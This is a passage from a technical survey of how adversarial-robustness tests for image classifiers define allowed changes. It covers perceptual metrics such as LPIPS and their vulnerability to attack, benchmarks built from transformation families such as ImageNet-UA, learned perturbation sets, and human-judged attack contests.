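An attack under this rule looks for the picture within the LPIPS budget that most favours a wrong label. With a pixel norm, it is easy to pull a picture back inside the budget, but here the boundary depends on a whole network. Laidlaw's group offers two approximate methods:

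- Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) treats $\phi$ as roughly linear near the current picture, calculates the most damaging small step, and then corrects any overshoot.
- The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) lets the picture leave the budget during the search but charges a penalty for it, maximising $\mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)-\lambda\max(0,\,d(x,x')-\varepsilon)$. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the lead of the best wrong label over the correct one. If the search ends outside the budget, the attack makes the penalty $\lambda$ ten times larger and tries again.

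*Perceptual adversarial training* (PAT) then trains a classifier on images generated by a faster version of LPA, with their original labels. The network that measures distance can be separate or the classifier itself, in which case the measure changes during training.

The table shows the percentage of pictures that each model still labels correctly on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The PAT model, which measured distance with its own features, did not train on any of the five attacks in the middle columns. "All five" counts only the pictures that a model labels correctly under every one of those attacks.

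| Trained against | Unaltered | Warping | Recolouring | JPEG | L2 | L-infinity | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 81.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 10.8 | 3.7 | 55.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 56.6 | 41.0 | 46.1 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| LPIPS (PAT) | 72.6 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 53.0 | 37.7 | 45.0 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

This is a strong result for attacks the model wasn't trained on. Laidlaw's group explains it by showing that LPIPS gives similar distances to different kinds of attack that people notice about equally often, while pixel norms give them very different distances. A pixel-norm budget would therefore have to be huge to cover warping.

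The last column is much less encouraging, because an attack with an LPIPS budget still succeeds almost every time. PAT improves robustness under other, narrower rules, but it doesn't produce a model that is robust under its own.

Some of PAT's advantage may also come from training on larger changes than the stated budget allows. The fast attack used in training skips the final correction, so some training pictures lie outside the budget. When the researchers added the correction on CIFAR-10, accuracy against the combined attacks fell from 21.9% to 5.8%.

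### How well did LPIPS predict what people noticed?

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether LPIPS matches human perception of attacked pictures. Online participants saw an original and its attacked version for one second each, in random order, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three budgets each. Participants called identical pairs "different" 4.1% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate.

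An attack's average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of its pairs that people called different. LPIPS can therefore rank attacks by how noticeable they are, but a perturbation rule has to be right about each picture, and this correlation only compares averages over groups of pictures.

With the same LPIPS budget of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the changes made by the PPGD attack and 27% of those made by LPA. LPA was also the stronger attack, with a success rate of 98.4% against 68.6% for PPGD, each tested on a model trained to resist it. Some of the gap in how often people noticed the changes could arise because PPGD leaves part of its budget unused. We would also expect a gap if a stronger search finds pictures whose LPIPS distance understates how different they look.

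According to the paper, LPA reduces the best ImageNet-100 model's accuracy to 2.4% "while remaining imperceptible". "Imperceptible" seems too generous, because people noticed the change in 27% of pairs, more than six times the false-alarm rate. For comparison, they noticed 11% of L-infinity changes with a budget of 4/255 and 39% with 8/255.

### The measure is also a network

LPIPS is itself a neural network, so an attacker can search for pictures that it scores wrongly, just as with the models it is meant to help test. LPA includes this search because it penalizes a change when the LPIPS distance is too large, but not when people would see a difference. Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about judging one model with another therefore applies to LPIPS.

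The errors can go in either direction, and Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) produced both kinds in *E-LPIPS*. One attack moved a photograph's pixels towards a completely different photograph, while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. With LPIPS based on the VGG network, the results were about 16 times as far from the original as the noisy copy in Euclidean distance, and some looked very different from the original. An LPIPS budget that allows the faint noise also allows these pictures, so the rule is unsound.

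In the other attack, they kept the Euclidean distance small and made the LPIPS distance as large as possible. The resulting LPIPS distance averaged 3.1 times the typical distance between two unrelated images in the dataset, though people would struggle to see any change. A rule based on LPIPS would exclude these harmless pictures, so it is incomplete as well. The first error is worse for a benchmark because it can put pictures with wrong labels into the test.

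Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, measured the second kind of error on a larger scale. They selected 12,227 BAPPS examples in which all five people had chosen the same version as closer to the original. They then altered that version by at most about four levels out of 255, trying to make the measure rate the other one as closer. The table shows how often each measure agreed with people on the unaltered examples, and the share of all examples on which it agreed with them and the attack failed to change its ranking. DISTS is another learned measure, which relies more on overall texture and less on exact positions.

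| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 80% | 61% |
| SSIM | 81% | 38% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 20% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 11% |
| DISTS | 91% | 72% |

LPIPS agrees with people much more often than Euclidean distance does on ordinary distortions, but much less often once someone has optimised the picture against it. A good score on BAPPS is little evidence of how LPIPS handles optimised pictures, because nobody designed the BAPPS distortions to mislead it. An adversarial test consists entirely of optimised pictures, so agreement on those is more relevant.

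Ghildyal and Liu assume that people's choices stay the same after the attack. They checked this by measuring pixel differences and looking at the pictures, but didn't collect new judgements. The assumption seems reasonable for such small changes when the original choice was unanimous.

DISTS holds up well against the attack in the table, but a different attack that changes a single pixel overturned 67% of its correct judgements. The single-pixel attack overturned 82% for LPIPS with AlexNet and only 18% for SSIM.

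### Can the measure resist attacks?

Kettunen and colleagues proposed an alternative, E-LPIPS, which applies the same random combination of shifts, flips, colour swaps, brightness changes and shrinking to both pictures, measures the LPIPS distance between them, and averages the distance over many such combinations. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions then tends to stop working.

The researchers repeated both attacks with full knowledge of this defence. The first attack could move pictures only 3 times as far as the noisy copy, down from 16 times. In the second, the distance fell from 3.1 times the typical value to 0.63 times. Agreement with people on BAPPS was 69.2%, about the same as for ordinary LPIPS.

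Similar randomisation had failed to protect classifiers. Kettunen's group suggests that it works better for a similarity measure because an attacker has to control the features in every layer, while fooling a classifier only requires changing its final output.

E-LPIPS has no robustness guarantee, however, and its robustness was measured with Euclidean distance in place of human judgement. Ghildyal and Liu later took pictures designed to fool ordinary LPIPS and tested them on other measures, including E-LPIPS. Their strongest combination of warping and pixel changes reversed 33% of E-LPIPS's correct judgements.

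*R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari et al., 2023) adversarially trains LPIPS on perturbed BAPPS images, keeping people's original choices as the correct answers. This makes the measure more stable under the kinds of attack used in training, but doesn't establish that it is stable under others. The method also relies on the assumption that people would make the same choice after every allowed change, as pixel-norm tests already do for labels.

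Some of the same researchers then produced a measure with a proof, *LipSim* (2023). It uses a *1-Lipschitz* network, which means that the features can't move further than the pixels do. If we simplify by taking $d$ to be the Euclidean distance between features, then for any third picture $z$

$$|d(x+\delta,z)-d(x,z)|\ \le\ \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2\ \le\ \|\delta\|_2$$

If $x$ is closer to one picture than to another by a margin $m$, no attack that changes $x$ by less than $m/2$ can make the other picture closer. *LipSim* uses a cosine distance, so its exact bound differs, but the idea is the same.

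This is a much stronger guarantee than E-LPIPS or R-LPIPS provides, but it concerns only the measure's own stability. It rules out sudden jumps in the score after tiny changes. A useless function that gives every pair of pictures a distance of 0 would satisfy the inequality too. The guarantee also covers only changes with a small Euclidean length. If a test uses *LipSim* as its only limit, an attack may change the pixels by any amount, and the proof doesn't establish whether a picture with a small *LipSim* distance looks like the original.

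### Robust measures that agree with people more often

Croce and colleagues report that *LipSim* and R-LPIPS both pay for their robustness with noticeably worse agreement on unattacked pictures. Their own approach avoids this cost. They start with CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, and measure similarity by the angle between two pictures' features. Standard CLIP is easy to attack, so they retrain its image encoder $\phi$ to keep the features of an attacked picture close to the features that the original encoder $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ gave the clean one:

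$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2\Big]$$

The training needs neither labels nor human judgements. For one version of CLIP, it raised agreement with people on NIGHTS from 85.1% to 91.1%. Under attacks of up to 4/255, agreement rose from 0% to 71.8%. Improvement in both figures is surprising, because making a network more robust usually reduces its accuracy somewhat. Both may have improved because the retrained network relies less on tiny details that people ignore.

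The results on BAPPS are weaker. Agreement rose from 69.1% to 74.1% on unattacked pictures but was only 20.3% under attack, so an attacker can still overturn most of the measure's judgements about low-level distortions. As with R-LPIPS, there is no proof of robustness, and the tests cover only small pixel changes.

Croce's group does offer some evidence about larger changes. They adjusted a plain grey picture until its features matched those of a photograph. With standard CLIP, the result looked like noise, although CLIP scored it as very similar to the photograph. With the retrained version, the result recognisably showed the photograph's subject. This experiment tests for the more harmful kind of error, which is scoring very different pictures as close. The examples are encouraging, but a few reconstructions can't show how often people would agree with the measure across all the pictures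 an attack might find.

Adversarial training also seems to help a measure track content. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* found that LPIPS could separate large changes that keep a CIFAR-10 picture's label from those that alter it when it used an adversarially trained network, but not when it used an ordinary AlexNet. The paper also acknowledges, in line with Lemma 4, that finding a measure aligned with people is as hard as building a network that reproduces their labels. A tester who uses a robust network to define the allowed changes therefore has to check the network's judgements against people's first, on pictures optimised to fool it.

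## Can a test use only transformations known to preserve content?

A tester who can't trust any measure of visual similarity can instead decide in advance which changes are harmless, such as rotating, shifting or dimming a picture, and how large each may be. Gilmer and colleagues suggested this constructive approach as more practical in the short term, since a good measure of content may take a long time to develop.

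Each kind of change, or family, is a function $T$ that takes a picture $x$ and a few settings $\theta$, such as an angle. The perturbation rule is then

$$R(x)=\{T(x,\theta) : \theta\in\Theta\}$$

where $\Theta$ is the range of settings that the tester allows. For rotation, it might contain every angle from −30 to 30 degrees. An attack searches this range for a setting that makes the model err, and the test scores the model against the original label.

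### Soundness depends on the range

A handwritten 6 turned by 10 degrees is still a 6, but turned by 180 degrees it is a 9. Somewhere in between, people start to disagree about which digit it is. Whether rotation is a sound transformation therefore depends on the angles the tester chooses.

The safe range also differs between images. An 8 turned upside down is still an 8, so limiting all digits to 30 degrees excludes many harmless rotations. The tester knows the labels of the test images and could set a separate limit for each digit, which would allow more harmless rotations without allowing any that change the digit.

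Whether a colour change preserves content also depends on the task. Image programs often describe a hue as a position on a wheel, and a third of a turn takes red to green. On a photograph of a traffic light, that shift is harmless if the task is to name the object, but it reverses the answer if the task is to decide whether a car should stop. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models on many kinds of visible change, including random hue shifts of up to half a turn in either direction, a range that covers the whole wheel. ResNet-50, a widely used network, lost 14.6% of its correct ImageNet answers under these shifts. Some of the lost answers may be for things like goldfinches, whose colour helps to identify them, but the study did not include human labels for the recoloured pictures.

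If an attack can combine families of transformations, the tester has to set ranges for the combinations as well as for each family. People may be able to read a digit at half its normal size, or a blurred digit at full size, but not a digit that is both small and blurred.

### A small space is easier to search

A rotation has one setting and a shift has two, so a program can try nearly all the combinations. Whole-degree rotations from −30 to 30 and whole-pixel shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 61 × 7 × 7 = 2,989 versions of a picture. If a model labels all of them correctly, it could fail within these ranges only at settings between the steps. A program can't search a pixel-norm ball this way, because all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change independently. A test can therefore measure robust accuracy almost exactly for a small family of transformations, whereas a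 pixel-norm attack usually gives only an upper bound.

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, by Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, is the best-known study of this kind. It first appeared in 2017 and showed that leading image classifiers were vulnerable to simple rotations and translations (shifts). Gilmer and colleagues cite it as evidence that even randomly chosen transformations are an effective way to find errors, which suggests that people can fool a model without access to its internals.

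However, trying every combination of settings is slow. Classifying all 2,989 versions of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 149 million classifications per model. Each extra transformation parameter multiplies that total, so the method works only for families with very few parameters.

### Rewriting the background of a digit

Gilmer and colleagues' background attack on MNIST follows a rule of this kind, but has far more settings than a rotation. It reduced the accuracy of the best defence of the time, by Madry and colleagues, to 0%, although many earlier attempts to break that defence within its perturbation budget had failed.

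A pixel counts as foreground if it is within a Manhattan distance of 2 (at most two horizontal or vertical steps in total) of a pixel brighter than 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every other pixel is background, and the attacker can set it to any value. A single bright pixel therefore makes a diamond of 13 pixels, including itself, off limits to the attacker. For a 1 drawn as a white stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, away from the edges of the image, the foreground is 108 of the 784 pixels. The attacker can change the other 676, or 86% of the image.

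Gilmer's group expected the defence to fail because it was not designed for this kind of change. The formula is specific to MNIST, but they point out that a motivated attacker could mark out the background of any picture by hand.

This rule isn't strictly sound. On that same 1, an attacker could draw the top bar of a 7 and stop two pixels short of the stroke, and many people would probably read the result as a 7 with a small gap. The attacker could also erase a faint grey part of a stroke if it lies far enough from any bright pixel to count as background. The defence did fail on the published examples, because anyone can see which digits they show. But a benchmark that applied the mask automatically would need people to check the attack's pictures.

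The second attack adds a line to the digit at a random angle. The attacker uses no information about the model's weights, design or training data, and tries another line if one doesn't work. The median number of tries to find an error was six. If every line had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about one in nine.

The number of tries an attacker gets matters in practice. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban someone the first time it catches them uploading a prohibited picture. An attacker with a one-in-nine chance of evading detection would usually be banned, but a group with many accounts could keep trying. They argue that defences should handle such simple attackers first, since a sophisticated attacker can make all the same changes and choose among them better.

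### Why keep some families secret from the model?

If a list of harmless changes is public, a defender can train a model on exactly those changes. Unless attackers are limited to the same list, a high score might then show only that the model was trained on the changes being tested. Gilmer and colleagues mention that networks trained on distorted text from CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs, can read it better than people do.

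They therefore proposed holding out one or more families during training and using them only in the test. For example, a model trained on rotations and blur might be tested on drawn lines. This simulates an attacker doing something the defender hasn't anticipated. They expected held-out tests to be more reliable than worst-case searches, which have often missed attacks that later researchers found. But they didn't expect random changes alone to show how a model would perform against an intelligent adversary.

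Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, combined held-out families with a search for damaging settings. They built a collection of 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and chose eight for a benchmark called ImageNet-UA:

- *Wood* lays a pattern like the rings of a tree over the picture.
- *Glitch* turns the picture grey, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar.
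- *JPEG* changes the numbers that the JPEG format uses to store a compressed picture, then decodes them.
- *Gabor* covers parts of the picture with a striped kind of noise.
- *Kaleidoscope* overlays coloured polygons.
- *Pixel* divides the picture into blocks and averages the colours in each, as in a low-resolution image.
- *Elastic* warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber.
- *Snow* adds snowflakes of varying brightness.

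Each attack $A$ has a list of adjustable values $\delta$, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and a limit on their size:

$$S_x^{A,\varepsilon}=\{A(x,\delta) : \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

Unlike a pixel-norm budget, this norm limits the settings $\delta$, not the difference between the pictures. The attack uses the model's gradients to find damaging values of $\delta$, as an ordinary attack does with pixels. Unoptimised versions lower accuracy moderately, and optimised ones lower it much further.

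Kaufmann's group chose three strengths for each attack and mainly reports results for the middle one. They ran a study with people to check whether attacks at that strength preserve content. Their rules forbid training on the test attacks and require that attackers be able to compute the model's gradients. Defenders may tune their methods on the other 11 attacks.

The score, *unforeseen adversarial accuracy* or UA2, is the plain average of a model's accuracy under the eight attacks:

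$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

The table's figures are percentages. The last column gives each model's accuracy under whichever of the eight attacks lowered it most. DINOv2 is a network trained on 142 million unlabeled images, and ConvNeXt is a newer design than ResNet.

| Model and training | Unaltered | L-infinity, 4/255 | UA2 | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
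| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, against L-infinity attacks | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, against L2 attacks | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-base, against L-infinity attacks | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 (JPEG) |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 (Snow) |

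Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that robustness to unforeseen attacks is distinct from robustness to pixel-norm attacks. For example, the large ConvNeXt-V2 has no robustness to L-infinity attacks, but its UA2 score is almost twice that of the ResNet-50 trained against them. The two kinds of robustness are still related. Among the three ResNet-50 models, training against pixel-norm attacks raised UA2 from 1.6% to 10.0% in one model and 13.9% in another. Kaufmann and colleagues also find that general progress in computer vision has at least partly improved UA2 but done little for pixel-norm robustness.

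### The list shapes the score

They also recommend training against L2 attacks instead of L-infinity ones, on the grounds that L2 training generalises better. For the two ResNet-50 models in the table, the whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack, under which the L2 model scores 39.7% and the L-infinity model 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4% respectively. The recommendation may hold for other models, but a different choice of eight attacks could have reversed the ranking of these two.

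Averaging also assumes that each attack is equally likely, whereas a real attacker would choose the one that works best. The ConvNeXt-base has a UA2 score of 22.3% but labels only 2.5% of pictures correctly under the Kaleidoscope attack, so it can't score above 2.5% against an attacker who can use any of the eight. Laidlaw and colleagues' count of the pictures that a model labels correctly under every attack is a better measure against such an attacker. UA2 suits a defender who expects some unknown kind of change and has no reason to think that an attacker will look for the model's greatest weakness.

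It is also unclear how different a family must be to count as held out. Zimmerli and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 models further on pictures covered with a semi-transparent grid of polygons. Two of the three were trained only on triangles, but masks made of five-sided and 20-sided polygons turned fewer than 16% of each model's correct answers into errors, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for the original network. The models did worse when the masks had an unfamiliar colour scheme. They would therefore have seemed to generalise better on a benchmark that held out pentagons than on one that held out colours, although both are versions of the same mask.

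### Learning the allowed changes from examples

Some harmless changes are hard to write as a formula. If someone moves the lamp in a room, shadows change shape and shiny surfaces pick up new highlights. It is much easier to photograph the room before and after. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) use such pairs, each with an original picture $x$ and a changed version $\tilde x$, to learn both the kind of change and its range.

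Their method trains a generator $g$, a network that takes the original and a short list of numbers $z$ and produces a new version. Different values of $z$ might move the light or dim it. The perturbation rule contains everything that the generator can produce when $z$ stays within a chosen radius:

$$S(x)=\{g(z,x) : \|z\|\le\varepsilon\}$$

To train it, they use a *conditional variational autoencoder*, which has three parts. An encoder looks at both pictures in a pair and summarises the difference between them as a range of likely values for $z$. A decoder, which becomes the generator $g$, rebuilds the changed picture from the original and $z$. A third network, called the prior, predicts likely values of $z$ from the original alone. Training maximises

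$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|\tilde x,x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x\mid z,x)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid \tilde x,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution over $z$ and the prior's, which penalises the encoder for using values of $z$ that are unlikely under the prior. This keeps the useful values in a compact region. The tester can then discard the encoder, scale the values to a standard size, and search a ball around the prior's prediction.

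Wong and Kolter give two formal criteria for a good learned rule. The *necessary subset* property requires the rule to contain a close approximation of each observed change. For a pair $(x,\tilde x)$ and a permitted error $\delta$, it holds if

$$\text{there is an } x'\in S(x)\text{ with } d(x',\tilde x)<\delta$$

where $d$ is a distance such as the mean squared error. If the tester photographed a room with the lamp on the left, some setting of the generator has to reproduce that photograph almost exactly.

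The *sufficient likelihood* property concerns random sampling instead of a worst-case search. It requires the observed change to be reasonably probable when the program draws $z$ at random from the allowed region:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\varepsilon}\big[p_\theta(\tilde x)\big]\ge\delta,\qquad \theta=g(z,x)$$

Here $\delta$ is a minimum likelihood, and $p_\theta$ is a bell curve centred on the generated picture. This property matters when the tester wants realistic random variants, for example as extra training data.

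Wong and Kolter prove that successful training produces both properties. If the decoder rebuilds the pictures well and the penalty is small, some $z$ within a calculable radius reproduces the changed picture with a calculable error. As training approaches its theoretical best, that error goes to zero and the radius approaches one that contains any chosen share of the prior's bell curve. Once the tester has picked the share, the training data determines the range. They acknowledge that real networks may never reach this limit.

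They tested the method on rotated, shifted and skewed MNIST digits, corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and photographs of scenes under different lighting. For the MNIST digits, they could compare the learned rule with a known formula. For the lighting photographs, the closest generated picture had an error of 0.006, and a typical random one had an error of 0.049. A random picture should have a larger error because its lighting usually differs from that of the photograph.

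Both criteria test whether the rule includes the observed changes, not whether every generated picture preserves content. A rule that allows all images satisfies the necessary subset property with zero error. Wong and Kolter make this point about pixel-norm balls, which they describe as containing all possible observations, though that is true only if the budget is large enough. Sufficient likelihood discourages rules that allow too much but doesn't prevent them. If 99% of a generator's output is perfect and 1% shows the wrong object, it loses only about 1% of its likelihood, but an attack searches for damaging pictures and may well find that 1%.

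Good training pairs don't guarantee a sound rule either. The generator is a neural network, and it may fill in the gaps between its examples wrongly. A tester who uses it still has to show people some of the pictures it generates, especially those an attack has selected.

### Setting the range by asking people

Testers can also set the range directly from human labels. They increase the strength of a change in steps, ask people to label the results, and stop before people's accuracy falls too far. This measures content preservation for the actual task, though testers have to decide how large a drop is acceptable.

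Zimmerli's group did something similar with their polygon masks. They chose the mask that was strongest against several of their models, a seven-by-seven grid of hexagons, each with a second hexagon inside it. They applied it to ImageNette, a collection of pictures from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, at opacities of 0, 64, 96 and 128 out of 255. Six people labelled 25 pictures at each opacity, choosing among the ten classes with no time limit. The table compares their average accuracy with that of three models, which labelled the whole collection.

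| Opacity | People | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained on triangle masks | DINOv2-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 97.3% | 89.3% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| 96 | 96.0% | 52.1% | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| 128 | 93.3% | 26.2% | 87.2% | 86.5% |

Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that the attacked images are valid at every opacity, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that most of them are. At the highest opacity, six people gave 150 answers, 140 of them correct. If the answers were independent, the true accuracy would probably be between about 88% and 96%.

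But answers about the same picture aren't independent, so if all six people saw the same 25 pictures, the effective sample is smaller than the number of answers. One unreadable picture could account for six of the ten errors. Even if all 25 pictures were readable, as many as 11% of the pictures in the whole collection could plausibly be unreadable.

This is enough to show that the ordinary ResNet-50 has a real weakness, since no plausible number of invalid images would explain an accuracy of 26%, but not to rank people against the best models. The paper says that those models misclassify about 13% of images that people identify correctly, but 13% is the models' total error rate. People also made errors, and the study doesn't show that they correctly identified the images the models got wrong. The measured gap is only about six percentage points, and the low end of the human range is close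 to the models' scores.

The choice of classes also limits the result. With much of the picture covered, someone can still tell a church from a parachute but might not be able to tell two dog breeds apart. The study also applied this mask to the full 1,000-class ImageNet task, where it turned 99.6% of ResNet-50's correct answers into errors at the highest opacity. The test with people doesn't show that the mask is sound for that task, because they never had to make such fine distinctions.

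### No list covers everything

With enough checking, a tester can build a list of transformation families and ranges that is sound, or very nearly so. A list that was also complete could be used in place of the classifier, so completeness is not achievable in practice.

Combinations alone make the list grow quickly. Eight families give 255 selections of one or more, even if their order doesn't matter. Every selection needs its own ranges, and none includes a kind of change that nobody has thought of. Testing also takes more computation, and *Position* notes that Kaufmann's group uses only eight of its attacks to keep evaluation on ImageNet efficient.

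Adding a sound family of transformations to a test can lower the share of pictures that a model labels correctly under every attack, but can't raise it. That share is therefore an upper bound on the model's robustness to all content-preserving changes. An average such as UA2 isn't an upper bound, because adding an attack that the model easily withstands would raise it.

A short list could still be informative if success on some families of transformations predicted success on others. *Position* reports that researchers have little theoretical understanding of when this happens, so a tester can't assume that a model robust to artificial snow will also be robust to glare or a cracked lens. Stronger regularisation, which constrains training to make a model less sensitive to changes in its input, can improve robustness to unforeseen attacks, but it also lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

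## How reliable are people as judges of adversarial images?

A tester who has people judge every altered picture doesn't need a distance metric, a learned similarity measure or a list of harmless changes. The attacker can submit any picture, and it counts if people agree on what it shows. But the tester must still choose what to ask people and how to turn their answers into a verdict.

### Bird, bicycle or neither

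*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest between defenders and attackers. A defender submits a model that classifies a picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstains. Attackers get the code and the trained model, and may submit any picture. They win if the model answers "bicycle" for a picture that human judges agree clearly shows a bird, or the reverse.

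A model may abstain on every picture an attacker sends, but it must correctly label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. This requirement is meant to stop defenders from submitting models that always abstain. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

At least three people judge each picture. They say whether it contains a bird or a depiction of one, then answer the same question about bicycles. A judge who answers "definitely yes" must also be confident that nobody else will guess "no". A picture is valid only if every judge answers "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object must also fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and must not be a toy, drawing or sculpture.

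This perturbation rule accepts very few invalid images, but it deliberately rejects some valid ones. For example, the contest rejects a photograph of a goldfinch half hidden by a leaf, even though the goldfinch is still a bird. This strictness is reasonable in a test where a single mistake ends a defender's run.

Requiring judges to be unanimous gives less protection when an attacker can submit many pictures. Suppose 60% of people would give the required answers about each of a set of doubtful pictures. Three independent judges would all do so 22% of the time. An attacker who submits ten such pictures, the daily limit for a team, then has a 91% chance of getting at least one accepted. Brown and colleagues partly address this by letting defenders appeal to a review board, which can ask more people.

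### A contest that stopped at the warm-up

Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* invited researchers to start with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. Two made changes limited by pixel norms, and the third rotated and shifted pictures. The warm-up needed no human judges. The full contest was to begin once somebody had conclusively beaten these attacks.

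The leaderboard on the project's page, GitHub's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, includes a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato that scored 100% on every test. The organisers wrote that they were verifying it and preparing to launch the full contest, a status that Ecosyste.ms's copy of the page dates to April 2020. A December 2025 listing, Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, shows no code changes since 17 September 2020. The human-judged contest apparently never took place.

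The perfect warm-up score is little evidence of robustness to arbitrary pictures. Brown and colleagues had written a few-line defence that completely stopped both pixel-norm attacks. It added random noise to the picture and rounded the model's output to 0 or 1, which removed the information the attacks needed but made the model no better at recognising birds. So the judging rules are well designed, but nobody has tested them against determined attackers.

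### Five judges and the original picture

A 2021 competition did reach human scoring. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes its three stages, each with 5,000 ImageNet images. A program scored the first two stages by multiplying three numbers: the attack's success rate, a number based on the LPIPS distance to the originals, and a number based on the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of two collections of images.

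In the final, the organisers ran the finalists' methods on unseen pictures and sent those that fooled the model to five annotators each. The annotators saw the original beside the attacked version. They voted on whether its meaning had changed, which set $S_s$ to 1 if the majority thought it had not and to 0 otherwise. They also rated the picture's quality on a five-level scale, and the average became $S_q$. A team's score was

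$$\sum_{x':\,f(x')\neq y} S_s(x')\cdot\frac{S_q(x')}{5}$$

The printed quality scale lists level 1 as the best and level 5 as the worst, so the formula would give higher scores to worse-looking images. The levels were presumably printed in reverse order, since the winning team treats a higher number as better.

The winners scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000. That total could come from 2,210 perfect pictures or about 3,680 of middling quality, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many pictures failed the vote on meaning. That count is what matters for a robustness test, because an ugly picture that still plainly shows a goldfinch is a fair test of a model.

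The winning method was an ordinary L-infinity attack. It tried budgets from 4 to 64 levels out of 255 and kept the smallest that fooled a separate group of models. The winners' paper, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), treats the quality score as a reward to maximise. Annotators who compare a picture with its original will tend to reward closeness to the original, which may explain why a method that kept its changes small won a contest for unrestricted attacks.

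Seeing the original may also make people too willing to vote that an altered image has kept its meaning. Someone who has just seen a picture of a goldfinch can often recognize the bird in a badly damaged copy, while someone who saw only the copy might not.

### Three conditions for an unrestricted attack

*SCOOTER*, by Dren Fazlija and colleagues, is the most careful attempt so far to measure how real attacked pictures look to people. It starts from a picture $x$ with exactly one correct label, which the model $f$ gives. An attack changes it to $x'$ by a method that no pixel norm limits. With $h$ again as people's most likely label, $x'$ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

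$$h(x')=h(x),\qquad f(x')\neq h(x'),\qquad \big|\mathbb{E}[R(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R(x)]\big|\le\Delta$$

The first condition is content preservation. The second is that the model's label for the changed picture differs from the label people give it. In the third, $R$ is a person's rating of how real a picture looks, and $\Delta$ is the largest difference in average ratings that still counts as negligible.

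The researchers call the third condition imperceptibility, but it is closer to what Gilmer and colleagues call non-suspicious, because the attacked pictures only have to look as real, on average, as photographs from the same source. ImageNet contains many old, badly lit photographs, so attacked pictures can have the same defects and still meet the condition.

### Choosing the raters

The researchers recruited people online who had reported fluent English and normal colour vision, then tested them. Recruits first had to read digits in five patterns of coloured dots, one of which contained no digit, and a single mistake disqualified them. Those who passed read an explanation of common edits, such as filters, recolouring and added noise, and then had to find the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Someone guessing would pass this second test 11% of the time.

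Participants who passed rated 106 pictures on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were unaltered, fifty came from one attack, and six were attention checks. Three checks were badly corrupted pictures that anyone should call modified, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Participants who failed two of the six were excluded. In the first experiment, 74 of 128 recruits gave usable ratings.

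This screening removes careless answers, but it also selects people who are good at spotting edits and have just been trained to do it. Participants knew the study was about modified pictures. Ordinary viewers would probably notice less, so the results are most relevant to an attacker who has to get past an alert inspector.

### How does an equivalence test work?

Most statistical tests assume that two groups are the same and look for evidence that they differ. Weak evidence of a difference doesn't show that the groups are the same, because the study may have been too small to detect one. A researcher who wants to show that attacked images look as real as unaltered ones therefore needs a different test.

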